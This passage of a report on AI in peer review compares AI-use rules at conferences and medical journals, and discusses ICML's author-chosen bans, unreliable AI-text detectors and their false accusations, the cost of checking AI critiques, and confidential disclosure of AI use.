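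The agency would then need to test the program on medical studies, because its developers had tested it only on psychology and economics. It would also have to publish the results and respond to critics. Some might object to combining the data at all, since journals prefer positive results and the original studies may report exaggerated effects. Lee accepts that people with the same evidence can disagree about this, and relies on Longino's conditions for open criticism to keep the argument productive.

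A later abstract, the University of Washington's *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, adds that toolmakers should fully report how they designed, trained and tested their tools. Lee admits that outsiders can do less with commercial models, which they can't inspect or change. To protect epistemic diversity, people applying the norm also need to ask what would happen if every funder used the same program. It could be reliable enough for judging single findings and still exclude the same kinds of study every time.

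### What conferences and journals allow

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* compared the rules for reviewers at 63 conferences on AI and language processing and 48 leading medical journals in May 2026.

| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI banned | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
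| Organisers run AI reviews | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

Conferences that allow some uses of AI in reviewing mostly permit help with language. Of the 18 journals that allow some uses, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript, usually to protect confidentiality. This does little to protect variety, because a reviewer could run a model on their own computer and still copy its criticisms. ICML's more permissive rule does more to protect variety, because it forbids reviewers to take their criticisms from a model.

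ICML also let authors choose whether their reviewers could use AI, and for 29% of main papers they insisted on a complete ban. Only 16% of the reviewers who stated a preference wanted a ban, while half would accept either rule. Many reviewers later admitted to breaking the rule that applied to them.

### What enforcement costs

ICML rejected papers by reviewers it caught breaking its rules, so a false accusation could get an innocent reviewer's paper rejected. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) reports that detectors remain unreliable, especially when people have edited the text or used AI for only part of it. With any given detector, the share of accusations that are false grows as fewer reviews break the ban. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 80% of the reviews that break the ban and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. If 5,000 of 50,000 reviews break the ban, it would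 correctly flag 4,000 and wrongly flag 450. If only 500 do, it would correctly flag 400 and wrongly flag 495.

Reviewers and authors who use AI only to improve their English are most at risk from AI detectors. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classified human reviews that an LLM had polished as AI-written. A conference that allows polishing can't use such a detector to tell permitted use from cheating. Strict bans also give people a reason to hide their AI use, which makes disclosures less useful for measuring homogenisation.

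Checking AI reviews also takes time. The scientists who judged reviews for Kim, Yoon and colleagues spent about nine and a half minutes on each criticism, on average. At that rate, checking an AI review with 36 criticisms would take nearly six hours, though an editor might not need to be so thorough. Journals could save some time by closely checking only the criticisms that might change a decision.

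Disclosing AI use takes less effort, but authors will do it honestly only if it doesn't count against them. A journal could ask every author the same few questions about AI and keep the answers from its reviewers until after the decision. It would still learn how many authors had taken their research question from the same model, and those who had used AI only for help with English would have little reason to hide it.
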